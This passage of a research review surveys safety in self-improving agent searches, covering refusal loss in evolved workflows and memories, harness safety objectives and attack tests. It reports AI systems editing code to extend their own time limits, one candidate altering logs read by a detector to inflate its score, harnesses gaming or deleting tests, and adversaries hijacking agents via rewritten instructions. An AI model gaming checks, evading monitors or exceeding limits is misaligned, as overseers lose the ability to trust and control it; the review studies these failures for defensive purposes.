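A reviewer who judged only the finished papers would probably notice none of these incidents. The incidents show what a model may do when a limit gets in its way and it can edit the code that sets the limit. They aren't evidence that search selects for this behaviour, because they happened within individual runs and no search had favoured systems that behaved this way.

The same freedom was sometimes useful. The developers had forgotten to create an output folder for one type of experiment, and in every run that produced a paper, the system found and fixed the error. Creating the folder and extending the time limit both remove an obstacle to finishing the experiment, but the developers wanted the time limit to stay.

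*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers. It argues that an optimiser can exploit any freedom its environment allows, including freedom its developers never thought to restrict. STOP and *The AI Scientist* are both consistent with this argument, but a collection of surprising cases can't show how common such behaviour is.

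### Refusals lost in a workflow search

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety before and after agents changed themselves. They use "misevolution" for any self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. In one experiment, they ran AFlow, a search over agent workflows, for 20 iterations on HumanEval's programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the model. They then gave the starting workflow and the best evolved one 160 requests to write malicious software.

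The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. HumanEval contains no harmful requests, so an agent could not raise its score by refusing fewer of them. The drop in refusals seems to have been a side effect of a change that helped with programming.

The winning workflow, which looked harmless, made three independent attempts at each task and then used a step called an ensemble to choose among them. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes in ordinary programming, but when the request is harmful, the ensemble can select a detailed malicious program over a vaguer or safer answer. In one example, it chose code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a simulation.

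If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, an ensemble that took any available answer over a refusal would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. This is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The match may be partly a coincidence, because they ran the model at a low randomness setting, where repeated attempts at the same request tend to give the same result. Telling the ensemble to pay attention to safety raised refusals only to 13.1%, which also suggests that its preference for detailed answers wasn't the whole cause.

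The experiment is good evidence that optimising for programming alone can weaken refusals. It covers one search with one model, though, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Memory built from harmless tasks

An agent can also change by storing lessons from earlier work and reading them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies over three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. Its refusal rate on the malicious-software requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Refusals fell much more than attack success rose, so many of the requests the agent stopped refusing still didn't lead to successful attacks.

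The agent's refusal rate rose to 66.9% when a prompt told it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. This supports the view that the agent was relying too heavily on past successes, but most of the earlier drop in refusals remained.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models short histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models then chose actions that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. Without the histories, none of the models did so. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the test shows that models follow bad precedents but not that agents will accumulate them. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and then associated refunds with good ratings. That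 is closer to gaming, because the customer's rating had become the proxy score.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind SpecBench), provides the broadest evidence on memory. It tested seven models on three safety benchmarks, two for web agents and one for simulated household robots. The memories came only from harmless tasks, and the models' parameters didn't change. With a fixed memory, attack success rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. Some increases are small enough to be noise, but their consistent direction is hard to dismiss.

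A longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues checked for this by replacing the memories with extra instructions of about the same length. The table shows attack success on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, for agents that added to their memory as they worked.

| Model | No memory | With memory | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
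| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore seems to have caused most of the increase. The control isn't perfect, because the extra instructions expanded on the agent's original ones, including any about safety, and could have made the agent slightly more careful. In the household tests, some models with the extra instructions did better than they had at the start.

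Human annotators then examined cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory supplied a routine for completing tasks, such as opening something and placing an object inside, and the agent followed it when it should have refused. In others, the memory mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format. These formatting cases made up 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, and at most 17% of the browser cases. In them, memory may have made the agents more capable rather than less cautious, since they may have been willing to do the harmful task from the start.

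Both papers found that agents became less safe, but by different amounts. Shao and colleagues found a 45-point fall in refusals for one coding model that had refused nearly everything. Zhao and colleagues found much smaller increases in unsafe behaviour, and many of their models were already unsafe in a large share of cases. The tests also measure different things, so the 45-point fall isn't a good guide to how much safety a typical agent would lose.

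Adding memories of refusing harmful requests kept the attack success rate lower but made the agents fail more harmless tasks. As with the confirmation step, a search that scored agents only on harmless tasks would favour dropping these memories, even if they made the agent safer overall.

### Vulnerable tools

Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks to test agents that write their own tools. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to create a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive. The second let the agent reuse the tool where a security flaw would matter. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In some cases the tool was vulnerable, and in others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

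This result is weak evidence on whether reusing tools makes agents less safe, because it includes no comparison with agents that wrote fresh code for the second task. The same model might well have made the same mistake again. But reuse clearly lets a mistake spread further, since one flawed tool can affect every later task that calls it.

### How much the harness alone changes measured safety

If harness edits can change safety this much, the same model should score differently on safety in different harnesses. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and in three common types of harness, with 60,112 scored evaluations. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unnecessary refusals.

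A harness that alternates between reasoning and actions and one that uses several cooperating agents each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. A map-reduce harness, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Harness type explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for choice of benchmark.

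These averages combine very different results from different models. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. So even if a search finds a harness that is safe with one model, it may not be safe with another.

Some of the change may come from the measurement. The map-reduce harness usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing the parts to separate calls. Gringras found that switching from multiple choice to free answers can by itself move a safety score by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. A candidate that reformats its questions could therefore look safer or less safe than its parent even if the two behave much the same in use.

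The small averages suggest that putting a model in a more elaborate harness doesn't automatically make it much less safe. They are consistent with the large loss of refusals in the AFlow experiment because the two experiments tested different things. Gringras used general-purpose harnesses on question-answering benchmarks, whereas the AFlow experiment sent requests for malicious programs to a workflow that AFlow had optimised for programming.

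### Selection, editing and existing faults

Unsafe behaviour in an evolved agent can come from the base model, from edits that weaken safety whatever their effect on the score, or from selection that favours less safe candidates. The base model can account for much of it. In the AFlow experiment, attacks on the starting workflow succeeded 54.4% of the time, about two thirds of the final rate of 83.1%.

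Comparing the same model before and after evolution separates faults present at the start from those that appeared later. The AFlow experiment and both memory studies make this comparison, but the tool experiment and *The AI Scientist* do not. None of these studies isolates the effect of selection. In the memory studies, no designs competed for a place in an archive, and the AFlow experiment measured safety only for the first workflow and the winner. STOP's improver did favour programs that broke their limits, but STOP gives no rates for this.

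To isolate selection, researchers could run a safety test on every candidate in a search without letting the search see the results. For each round, they would then calculate

effect of selection = average of the chosen parents − average of the archive

effect of editing = average of the children − average of the chosen parents.

The two effects add up to the total difference between the archive and the new children. The population geneticist George Price published a general version of this calculation for biological evolution in 1970.

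In the confirmation step example, suppose an archive holds ten agents with the step and ten without it, and none has any children yet. The DGM's weights give the agents with the step 47.4% of the draws, so selection lowers the step's expected share by 2.6 points. If 2% of edits delete the step by accident, editing lowers the share by about one more point. Selection causes most of the decline here, but editing would cause more if the step lowered task success by only half a point.

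## Ways to write safety into the search objective

The obvious way to stop a search from removing safeguards like the confirmation step is to choose parents partly for their safety. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety evaluations to SICA's benchmarks, so that each agent has to pass them before it can write the next version. Zhang and colleagues say the DGM might discover better safeguards if its evaluation criteria included safety. Neither team tested its proposal, although the DGM's hallucination experiment did optimise one measure of reliability.

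The effect of a safety test on the search depends on how its result enters the score. SICA's main run used four benchmarks, which together made up half of the total score. If safety were added as a fifth benchmark with equal weight, it would make up a tenth of the total. An agent that went from passing every safety test to passing half of them would lose 0.05, and could regain that by working 60 seconds faster on each problem. If safety were a pass mark instead, an agent that failed it could not make up for the failure with speed.

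Zhang and colleagues also consider giving the agents written principles from the start. A self-editing agent might not keep those principles, so they suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate the rest and halt it, but this too was only an idea. SICA had a monitor, a language model that checked on the running agent every 30 seconds by default and could cancel its work, but the agent could edit the monitor's code. Making such a monitor unmodifiable would fix that problem, but an agent might still defeat it by changing the information it relies on, as node 114 did when it changed the logs used by a detector it couldn't edit.

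### A weighted sum

Suppose a search has produced four candidates. T is the percentage of ordinary tasks a candidate solves, and R is the percentage of safety tests in which it does something harmful.

| Candidate | Tasks solved (T) | Harmful results (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 70 | 30 |
| Moderate | 60 | 20 |
| Careful | 50 | 5 |
| Refuser | 5 | 0 |

The simplest objective subtracts a penalty for risk from the task score:

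J = T − wR.

The search receives one number for each candidate and favours the highest. The designers must choose w, the number of points of task success they would give up to remove one point of risk. With w = 0.5, Reckless wins with a score of 55. With w = 2, Careful wins with 40. With w = 10, Careful falls to 0 and Refuser wins with 5.

Moderate doesn't win at any weight. At w = 0.8, Reckless and Careful both score 46 and Moderate scores 44. Reckless's lead over Moderate grows at lower weights, and Careful's grows at higher ones. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general weakness of weighted sums, which can miss some reasonable compromises whatever the weight. This may not matter much in practice, because better harnesses often improved functionality and security together on the secure-coding benchmarks they studied.

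### A hard limit

A hard limit separates the two scores:

maximise T, subject to R ≤ L.

The designers choose a limit L. The search discards any candidate above L, or at least bars it from becoming a parent, and ranks the rest by task score. Moderate wins with a limit of 25%, Careful wins with 10%, and only Refuser remains with 1%.

The advantage is that a higher task score can't make up for exceeding the limit. But once a candidate is under the limit, reducing its risk further doesn't improve its ranking. With L = 20%, the search would rank Moderate above Careful, even though Moderate causes harm four times as often. A strict limit can also prevent a search from starting if the initial agent exceeds it.

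One way around this is to set the limit relative to the starting agent. *MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this when choosing which result to use. It searches over an agent's instructions for a single query, and a candidate is eligible only if it is no worse than the original, within a set tolerance, on chosen objectives. If every candidate fails, the original remains available.

A limit can protect usefulness too. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for safer harnesses in which a candidate can become a parent only if it keeps at least 80% of the starting harness's successes on each measure of usefulness. If the starting agent in the example solved half its tasks, a candidate would have to solve at least 40% of the tasks, which would exclude Refuser.

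### A Pareto front

The search can also keep the objectives separate. Candidate a dominates candidate b if

T(a) ≥ T(b) and R(a) ≤ R(b), with at least one of the two strictly better.

The search keeps the Pareto front, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. All four candidates in the example are on it, including Reckless and Refuser. The search would drop a fifth candidate that solved 45% of tasks and caused harm in 10% of safety tests, because Careful does better on both measures.

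Developers don't have to choose a weight while the search runs, but they still have to choose an agent at the end. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring the trade-off because developers often have to pick a single design from the front. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, Jiang and colleagues started from an agent with a task score of 0.631 and a risk score of 0.275. Picking the best task performers from their pool of candidates gave scores of 0.750 and 0.263, while picking the safest gave 0.538 and 0.022. The safest choice therefore removed most of the risk but also some of the agent's original ability.

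Yu and colleagues explore the front by running several searches side by side, each with a different balance between the objectives. Each search minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best values found so far. In the example, those are 70% of tasks solved and no harmful results, so the formula is

g = max[λ(70 − T), (1 − λ)R].

With λ = 0.6, Moderate has the lowest value, 8, compared with 12 each for Reckless and Careful and 39 for Refuser. So this method can find the compromise that the weighted sum misses.

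Yu and colleagues make the "most balanced" harness their final choice, meaning the one whose lower score is highest. In the example, with safety measured as 100 − R, this rule picks Reckless, which scores 70 on both measures. The rule treats solving 70% of tasks and avoiding harm in 70% of tests as equally good. That may be reasonable when both scores are pass rates for generated code, but it makes little sense for choosing an agent that can delete databases.

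### A worst-case objective

The three forms above measure safety on a given set of tests. A worst-case objective has an adversary look for the attack that does most damage to each design:

maximise T(a) − w × (the highest R that any allowed attack on a can cause).

*MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) uses a version of this for systems of several cooperating agents. The adversary may rewrite the instructions of a fixed number of agents, but not their tools or which agents can communicate with each other. The search receives the system's quality without an attack, its safety under the strongest attacks found, and descriptions of those attacks.

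Suppose Careful is safe only because one agent reviews every action. If the adversary rewrites that agent's instructions, Careful causes harm in 80% of tests. Moderate's protections are mostly permissions built into its tools, so the worst attack raises its harm rate only to 35%. Reckless's rate rises to 90%, and Refuser's stays at zero because its tools block almost everything. With w = 1, Moderate now has the highest score, 25, and Careful's score falls to −30.

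The search's designers have to choose more numbers here, including the safety weight and how many agents the adversary may compromise. Nöther and colleagues set both to 1 in most experiments. Designers also have to decide how strong to make the adversary, because the result reflects only the worst attack it finds. Nöther and colleagues gave theirs 25 attempts per design and ran it on Qwen3-32B, because GPT-5.1, which designed the systems, was likely to refuse to attack them. A stronger adversary might find weaknesses that this one missed.

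| Objective | Choice | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w below 0.8 | Reckless |
| | w between 0.8 and 9 | Careful |
| | w above 9 | Refuser |
| Hard limit | L of 30% or more | Reckless |
| | L from 20% to just under 30% | Moderate |
| | L from 5% to just under 20% | Careful |
| | L below 5% | Refuser |
| Pareto front | None during the search | All four survive |
| Worst case | w below 0.18 | Reckless |
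| | w between 0.18 and 1.57 | Moderate |
| | w above 1.57 | Refuser |

### Penalties that are too small

A penalty works only if it is larger than the score gained by breaking the rule. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-search system AlphaEvolve, warns that if the objective is the score minus a weighted penalty, the search may reach a higher total by ignoring the constraint.

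This could easily happen to the confirmation step. Removing it gains two points of task success but adds half a point of risk, or one lost database in every 200 jobs. The search therefore keeps the step only if the penalty weight is more than 2/0.5 = 4 points per point of risk. A weight of 1 would remove the step, even though it may look even-handed.

Google Cloud's guide recommends substantially raising the penalty's weight. If that fails, it suggests telling the model in the problem description that any solution breaking the constraint is invalid, regardless of its score. A model can ignore that instruction, so it would be more reliable to have the evaluator refuse to score such solutions, in effect turning the penalty into a hard limit. The guide already recommends this for certain forbidden code operations.

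### Safety bought by refusing work

An agent that does nothing passes most safety tests. Wang and colleagues reproduced several published defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails. Without a defence, their GPT-4o-mini agent completed 27 of 60 ordinary tasks, and 282 of 560 attacks succeeded. With a defence called CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed none of the tasks. With another, MELON, it completed three.

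The choice of tasks matters here because this benchmark includes tasks in which the agent has to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources, which is hard for a defence that distrusts such sources. Results in *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) imply that CaMeL completed about 41% of tasks on a different benchmark, also with no successful attacks. The paper adds that a harness strict enough for one model can block too much with another, so changing the model could make a careful agent refuse too much.

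A simple remedy is to count only the runs that are both successful and safe. Refuser could then score at most 5%. This count requires new measurements, because the separate averages for success and safety don't show how often a run is both. If the same runs supplied both scores, Reckless could be successful and safe in anywhere from 40% to 70% of them, and Careful in 45% to 50%. The remedy doesn't work for tests made of harmful requests, where refusing is the right answer. Those tests need a matching set of harmless requests to reveal an agent that refuses everything.

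### Safety tests as targets

Once a safety score affects selection, candidates can game it, as node 114 did with its reliability score. A search against a fixed list of attacks could produce a harness that matches the wording of those attacks and blocks nothing else.

*EvoSafeHarness* uses a separate reviewer to reject rules that depend on quirks of the benchmark. In some of Wang and colleagues' runs, a program rejects code that contains benchmark identifiers or text copied from the attacks. Both checks should catch crude memorisation, but a harness can still exploit a flaw in the safety judge without mentioning the benchmark. Wang and colleagues also generate new attacks during the search and keep only those that succeed while the agent still completes the user's task, which excludes attacks that merely break the agent.

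Safety tests can also miss problems if they examine each edit separately. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports harness updates that were safe individually but unsafe together. For example, one edit might let an agent read customer records, and another might let it post questions to a public forum. Either could be harmless alone, but an agent with both could post customer data publicly, so the search needs to test the complete candidate.

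### Rare harms

A small safety test can easily miss a rare harm. If an agent causes harm in a fraction p of independent trials, it gets through n trials cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the test needs enough clean trials that

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent causes harm less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 trials if one fails. Most DGM candidates attempt only about 60 tasks, and 60 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 4.9%. An agent that causes harm 1% of the time would get through 60 trials without a failure 55% of the time.

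Searching over many candidates makes this harder. If 80 candidates all had a true rate of 1%, about four of them would pass 299 trials without a failure by luck. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5% across all 80, each would need 735 clean trials, or 58,800 in total. The designers could instead run a small test on every candidate and a large one, with new cases, on the final choice. This would take far fewer trials, but the search could still build new candidates from unsafe ones before that final test.

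Besides running random trials, developers can look for rare failures by searching through an agent's possible runs. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) describes a method that does this and scores the agent by how likely the relevant runs are. The method found unsafe behaviour that ordinary sampling missed.

Researchers have also started to limit errors across a whole search, so far mainly errors in judging performance. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) separates proposing a change from confirming it, and gives the entire run a fixed allowance for mistaken approvals. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the expected share of accepted updates that make an agent unacceptably worse. When its system accepted any update with a higher test score, an average of 45.59% of accepted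 updates brought no real improvement. Its statistical test reduced this to 2.78%.

A similar test could be used to decide whether an update is safe enough to keep, but small increases in risk could accumulate. Gao and colleagues compare each update with the current agent and allow a small loss. If a safety test let each update raise risk by up to half a point, ten accepted updates could raise it by nearly five points without breaking the rule. Also comparing each updated agent with the original would prevent this.

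## What searches with a safety objective have achieved

At least four research teams have run searches that reward safety as well as task performance, and all four report safer agents. The evidence that the gains hold up against new attacks ranges from fairly good to weak.

### AgentBreeder and its 79.4% uplift

The earliest of the four, *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025), used evolutionary search with several objectives to design multi-agent harnesses, which make several agents work together on a task. The resulting harnesses were tested on benchmarks for reasoning, mathematics and safety. Rosser and Foerster suspected that putting a model into a group of agents could create new behaviours and new openings for attack, and they wanted developers to find these before deployment. The search therefore had a "blue" mode to find harnesses that strengthen safety and a "red" mode to find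 harnesses that undermine it.

In blue mode, performance on the safety benchmarks rose by an average of 79.4%, while capability scores stayed the same or improved. Gringras later cited this as a "79.4% safety uplift" and took it as a sign that harness design is a major factor in safety. The figure measures the change in benchmark performance, not the share of harmful behaviour that the search eliminated. It is also hard to interpret without the starting score. If it is a relative gain, it could describe a rise from 10% to 17.9% of tests passed, or from 50% to 89.7%. Some of the change could also come from harnesses that reformat the benchmark's questions.

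*AgentBreeder* reports that when its search ran in red mode, harnesses vulnerable to attack emerged while the search was improving capability. A rising capability score therefore does not guarantee that a harness is getting safer.

### MaMa's designer and adversary

MaMa, the worst-case search by Nöther and colleagues, treats design as a Stackelberg security game. In such a game, a leader commits to a plan and a follower sees it before responding, so the leader's best plan is the one that holds up best against that response. In MaMa, the leader is a "meta-agent" that designs a system of cooperating agents, and the follower is a "meta-adversary" that takes over one of those agents by rewriting its instructions.

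A round of the game goes like this:

1. The meta-agent receives an earlier design from the archive, drawn with odds that favour a high combined score for quality and safety. It also sees the five most damaging attacks on that design.
2. It makes a small change, such as adding an agent or a tool, and so commits to a new design.
3. The search runs the new design ten times without an attack, and a judge model rates the quality of the work from 1 to 5.
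4. The meta-adversary makes 25 attempts to attack the design, learning from its five best attempts so far. Another judge rates the safety of what the system did, also from 1 to 5.
5. The design enters the archive with its quality score, its safety under the strongest attacks and a summary of those attacks.

After 25 rounds, the search picks the design with the highest sum of quality and safety under attack. Nöther and colleagues found that giving the adversary more than 25 attempts per design rarely made the five strongest attacks stronger.

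In one simplified example from the paper, the adversary took over a central planner whose orders went unchecked to the agents that carried them out. The meta-agent responded by adding an agent to filter the planner's orders. The adversary then had to attack the acting agents directly, which worked less well. Many of the final designs required one agent to request any action, a second to draft it and a third to approve it.

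The agents in these systems ran on Llama 3.3 70B. The starting systems already had common guardrails, such as giving each agent only the tools it needs, and they behaved well until the adversary took over an agent. In travel planning, for instance, the safety rating was 4.89 without an attack and 1.66 under the strongest attacks.

### Real exploits and adaptive attacks

Yu and colleagues apply their search, Harmony Harness, to writing secure code. On the SecRepoBench benchmark, the agent fills in a missing part of a real C or C++ project. The evaluator builds the project, runs its unit tests, and then runs a working exploit for a known vulnerability. The code counts as functional if the tests pass and secure if the exploit fails. On BaxBench, the agent writes a web application's backend, which the evaluator tests and attacks in a similar way. No model judges the result, so code can't score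 well just by looking neat.

The agent doesn't see the exploit while it writes code, but the model that edits the harness uses failed tests and crash reports from the parent's runs to decide what to change. Gemini 3.6 Flash both writes the code and edits the harness. The search keeps functionality and security as separate objectives, and it separates edits that should work anywhere from edits that suit one benchmark. In the finished harness, a planner chooses which components to use for each task.

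Wang and colleagues' system, Evolution Under Fire, minimises the share of prompt injection attacks that succeed while requiring a minimum level of usefulness. The main benchmark, AgentDyn, pairs 60 ordinary tasks with instructions from an attacker to make 560 attacked tasks. Separate checks record whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

The search has three stages. The first improves harnesses against the benchmark's own attacks. The second keeps the harnesses fixed and writes new attacks against those that had finished a task safely. The third improves harnesses again, with success against the new attacks as an extra objective. GPT-5 diagnoses the failures, edits the harnesses and writes the attacks.

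Parents come from the Pareto front, with an allowance for luck. If a candidate succeeds in s of n cases, the scheduler draws a value at random from the distribution

Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1)

and builds the front from these draws instead of the measured rates. For a rate near 50%, the draw typically differs from the measured rate by about 9 points with 28 cases, but only 2 points with 560. A candidate that looks slightly worse on a small test therefore still has a fair chance of becoming a parent.

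Wang and colleagues don't let candidates change the evaluator. A separate controller makes each candidate's model calls, runs its tools and records its scores. It also caps each task at 16 model calls, so that a candidate can't become safer simply by adding endless checks.

Choosing parents this way seems to have helped. With the same limit of 128 new candidates, 9.3% of attacks succeeded against the best harness from this method, compared with 19.1% when the search chose parents at random and 28.0% when it always edited its latest harness.

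The evidence that adaptive attacks help is weaker. After another 128 candidates, the search with adaptive attacks had found four sufficiently useful harnesses that let at most 32 of the 560 attacks succeed, while a matched search without them had found one. The paper also reports a larger difference among candidates at least as useful as the selected harness, with 17 successful attacks for the search with adaptive attacks and 146 for the other. But the selected harness appears to be the winner of the search with adaptive attacks, so this comparison uses a usefulness threshold at which that search happened to do well.

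### Results on unseen attacks and vulnerabilities

Yu and colleagues ran the clearest test. They split 90 SecRepoBench tasks into 30 for the search, 30 new tasks with familiar crash types, and 30 new tasks with crash types the search had never encountered. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the code was both functional and secure. The DGM in this comparison ran from its original code, with functionality and security combined into one score.

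| Harness | Search tasks | New tasks, familiar crash types | New tasks, unfamiliar crash types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 46.7 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| DGM | 60.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 |

The DGM's harness blocked 20 percentage points more exploits than the starting harness on the search tasks, but no more on the unfamiliar crash types. Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 on the unfamiliar types. On BaxBench, it gained 21.4 points on the search tasks and 10.7 on the less familiar ones. About half of Harmony Harness's security gain therefore carried over, which is good compared with the other methods in the study, but the search score still overstated the gain by a factor of about two.

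These tests are small, so the 20-point gain amounts to six more exploits blocked out of 30, and the 10.7-point gain to three out of 28. Yu and colleagues describe each rate as the mean of three runs. Such a mean over 30 tasks can change in steps of about 1.1 points, but every rate in their main SecRepoBench results equals a whole number of tasks out of 30. Either the runs barely differed, or the figures are closer to single runs than the description suggests. In both cases, the repeated runs do little to rule out luck in the choice of tasks.

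Results on other benchmarks make luck a less likely explanation. A harness evolved on BaxBench raised the SecRepoBench rate from 46.7% to 70.0%, and one evolved on SecRepoBench raised the BaxBench rate from 42.9% to 57.1%. Meta-Harness, an existing method that rewrites the whole harness as one block, did worse than the starting harness in both transfers.

The evidence is weaker that keeping the objectives separate caused these gains. With the other components held fixed, 76.7% of search tasks were functional and secure with separate objectives, compared with 70.0% with a weighted sum and 60.0% with a hard limit. The difference from the weighted sum is only two tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute their margin to the combination of methods, not to how the search compares objectives.

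Nöther and colleagues tested MaMa's designs against kinds of attack that the search hadn't used. In a targeted attack, the adversary must make a particular agent take a particular harmful action. Injection attacks arrive through a tool's output. Each cell below gives the result for the starting guardrails, then for MaMa's design.

| Environment | Safety under the search's own kind of attack (1–5) | Targeted attacks that succeed | Injection attacks that succeed |
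|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 1.7 → 3.8 | 56% → 17% | 21% → 1% |
| Personal assistant | 1.5 → 3.8 | 39% → 15% | 46% → 24% |
| Financial articles | 2.5 → 4.3 | 9% → 5% | 0% → 0% |
| Code generation | 3.2 → 4.6 | 47% → 25% | 10% → 10% |

The targeted attacks are the most convincing of these tests because fixed rules decide whether an attack succeeded, so the improvement can't be due to a design that merely scores well with the judge model. The injection results are mixed. MaMa's code-generation design was no real improvement on the starting guardrails, and a simple instruction to treat marked text as data did slightly better, with attacks succeeding 8% of the time.

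Most of the designs also stayed fairly safe when the adversary controlled three agents instead of one. Safety dropped steeply when it controlled more than four, which is unsurprising because those were most of the system's agents.

Wang and colleagues report the largest drop in successful attacks, from 282 of 560 to 17, but the same 560 cases had guided the search, and the paper describes no separate set of attacks for a final test. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but it could come from a harness tuned to recognise those particular attacks.

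Without further changes, the harness cut successful attacks on a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 180 to 5. This shows that the defence doesn't depend on the quirks of GPT-4o-mini, the model used in the search. Because the attacks were the same, the test doesn't show that the defence works against new ones.

The adaptive attacks suggest that the headline rate, 0.9% on the benchmark's own attacks, is too optimistic. With the Qwen model, 58 of the 82 adaptive attacks succeeded against the starting harness and 15 (18%) against the evolved one. The search had already used these attacks to improve its harnesses, so they aren't an unseen test. They are also harder than average, because the search kept only attacks that had succeeded against at least one harness.

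### The cost in capability

Most of the searches made agents safer without much loss of ability. The table compares each starting harness with the evolved one. Lower safety figures are better for prompt injection and for Agent-SafetyBench, a broader test of agent behaviour.

| Study and test | Safety measure | Task measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, SecRepoBench, unfamiliar crash types | Exploits blocked: 46.7% → 66.7% | Tests passed: 70.0% → 73.3% |
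| Yu and colleagues, BaxBench, less familiar tasks | Exploits blocked: 46.4% → 57.1% | Tests passed: 57.1% → 64.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | Attacks that succeed: 50.4% → 3.0% | Ordinary tasks done: 45.0% → 46.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentDyn, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Attacks that succeed: 32.1% → 0.9% | Ordinary tasks done: 68.3% → 65.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe responses: 82.6% → 62.0% | Helpful responses: 54.8% → 48.3% |

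The simple starting harnesses probably help explain why so little functionality was lost. The one in Harmony Harness could do little more than read files, write files and run commands, which left plenty of room to improve both scores at once, for example by adding a tool that builds the code and reports errors. By the last generation of one SecRepoBench run, a single harness was the best on both functionality and security, so choosing it required no trade-off. Yu and colleagues say that their method should matter most where the two objectives conflict, and call finding such cases the most important next step.

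On CWEval, a set of 357 short programming tasks in five languages, the BaxBench harness improved security but slightly reduced functionality. Compared with a single attempt by the model in the Claude Code harness, security rose from 73.9% to 89.4%, while functionality fell from 91.9% to 89.9% overall and by 6.7 points in Python. Most developers would probably accept this trade, but the comparison is between a multi-step workflow and a single attempt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

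The safer harnesses can also use more tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). On BaxBench, Harmony Harness used about 63,000 tokens per task, roughly twice as many as the starting harness. Some of the gain may come from this extra processing. A fairer baseline would give the starting harness the same number of tokens, perhaps by letting it review and revise its code.

An agent can become too cautious about specific actions even when it does ordinary tasks as well as before. To check for this, Wang and colleagues had users openly request the same actions that the attackers had tried to trigger. With GPT-4o-mini, the starting harness carried out all 28 of these requests, and the evolved harness carried out 25. Tests of ordinary tasks alone would have missed this modest loss.

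The clearest loss was on Agent-SafetyBench, where helpful responses fell by 6.5 points, a drop that the search's 80% floor on usefulness allowed. The other defences in the comparison lost at least as much helpfulness or made a smaller difference to safety, so this may still be a reasonable trade-off for a weak model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

In the MaMa experiments, quality stayed about level in travel planning and rose in the other three environments in the table of attacks. Searching for quality alone produced only slightly higher quality, and sometimes lower. But when Nöther and colleagues prepared for stronger attackers by letting the adversary control three agents during the search, the personal assistant's quality rating fell from 3.4 to 1.5, while its safety rating rose only from 4.0 to 4.2. In code generation, both ratings fell. Nöther and colleagues conclude that more adversaries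 during the search lead to safer systems, but these figures support that only in some environments.

### Gamed safety scores

Yu and colleagues report the one clear case of gaming in these studies, a harness with perfect scores of 100/100/100. They class it as reward hacking and conclude that a candidate can exploit any acceptance rule that relies only on feedback from the search tasks, including their own. They therefore recommend checking safety on held-out tasks before accepting a candidate. Their main experiments used held-out tasks to evaluate the finished harness, but not to select candidates during the search.

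Ordinary overfitting was also a problem, and only testing on held-out tasks revealed it. One harness that had evolved to maximise its search score produced functional and secure code on 35.0% of those tasks, compared with 43.3% for the harness it started from.

Several checks in Harmony Harness address the kind of tampering seen in the DGM. Candidates can edit the harness's tests of its own code, and the easiest way to pass a failing test is to delete it. The search therefore rejects any candidate that has dropped one of its parent's test assertions. This rule is useful, but a candidate could still make an assertion meaningless, for instance by changing the value it checks.

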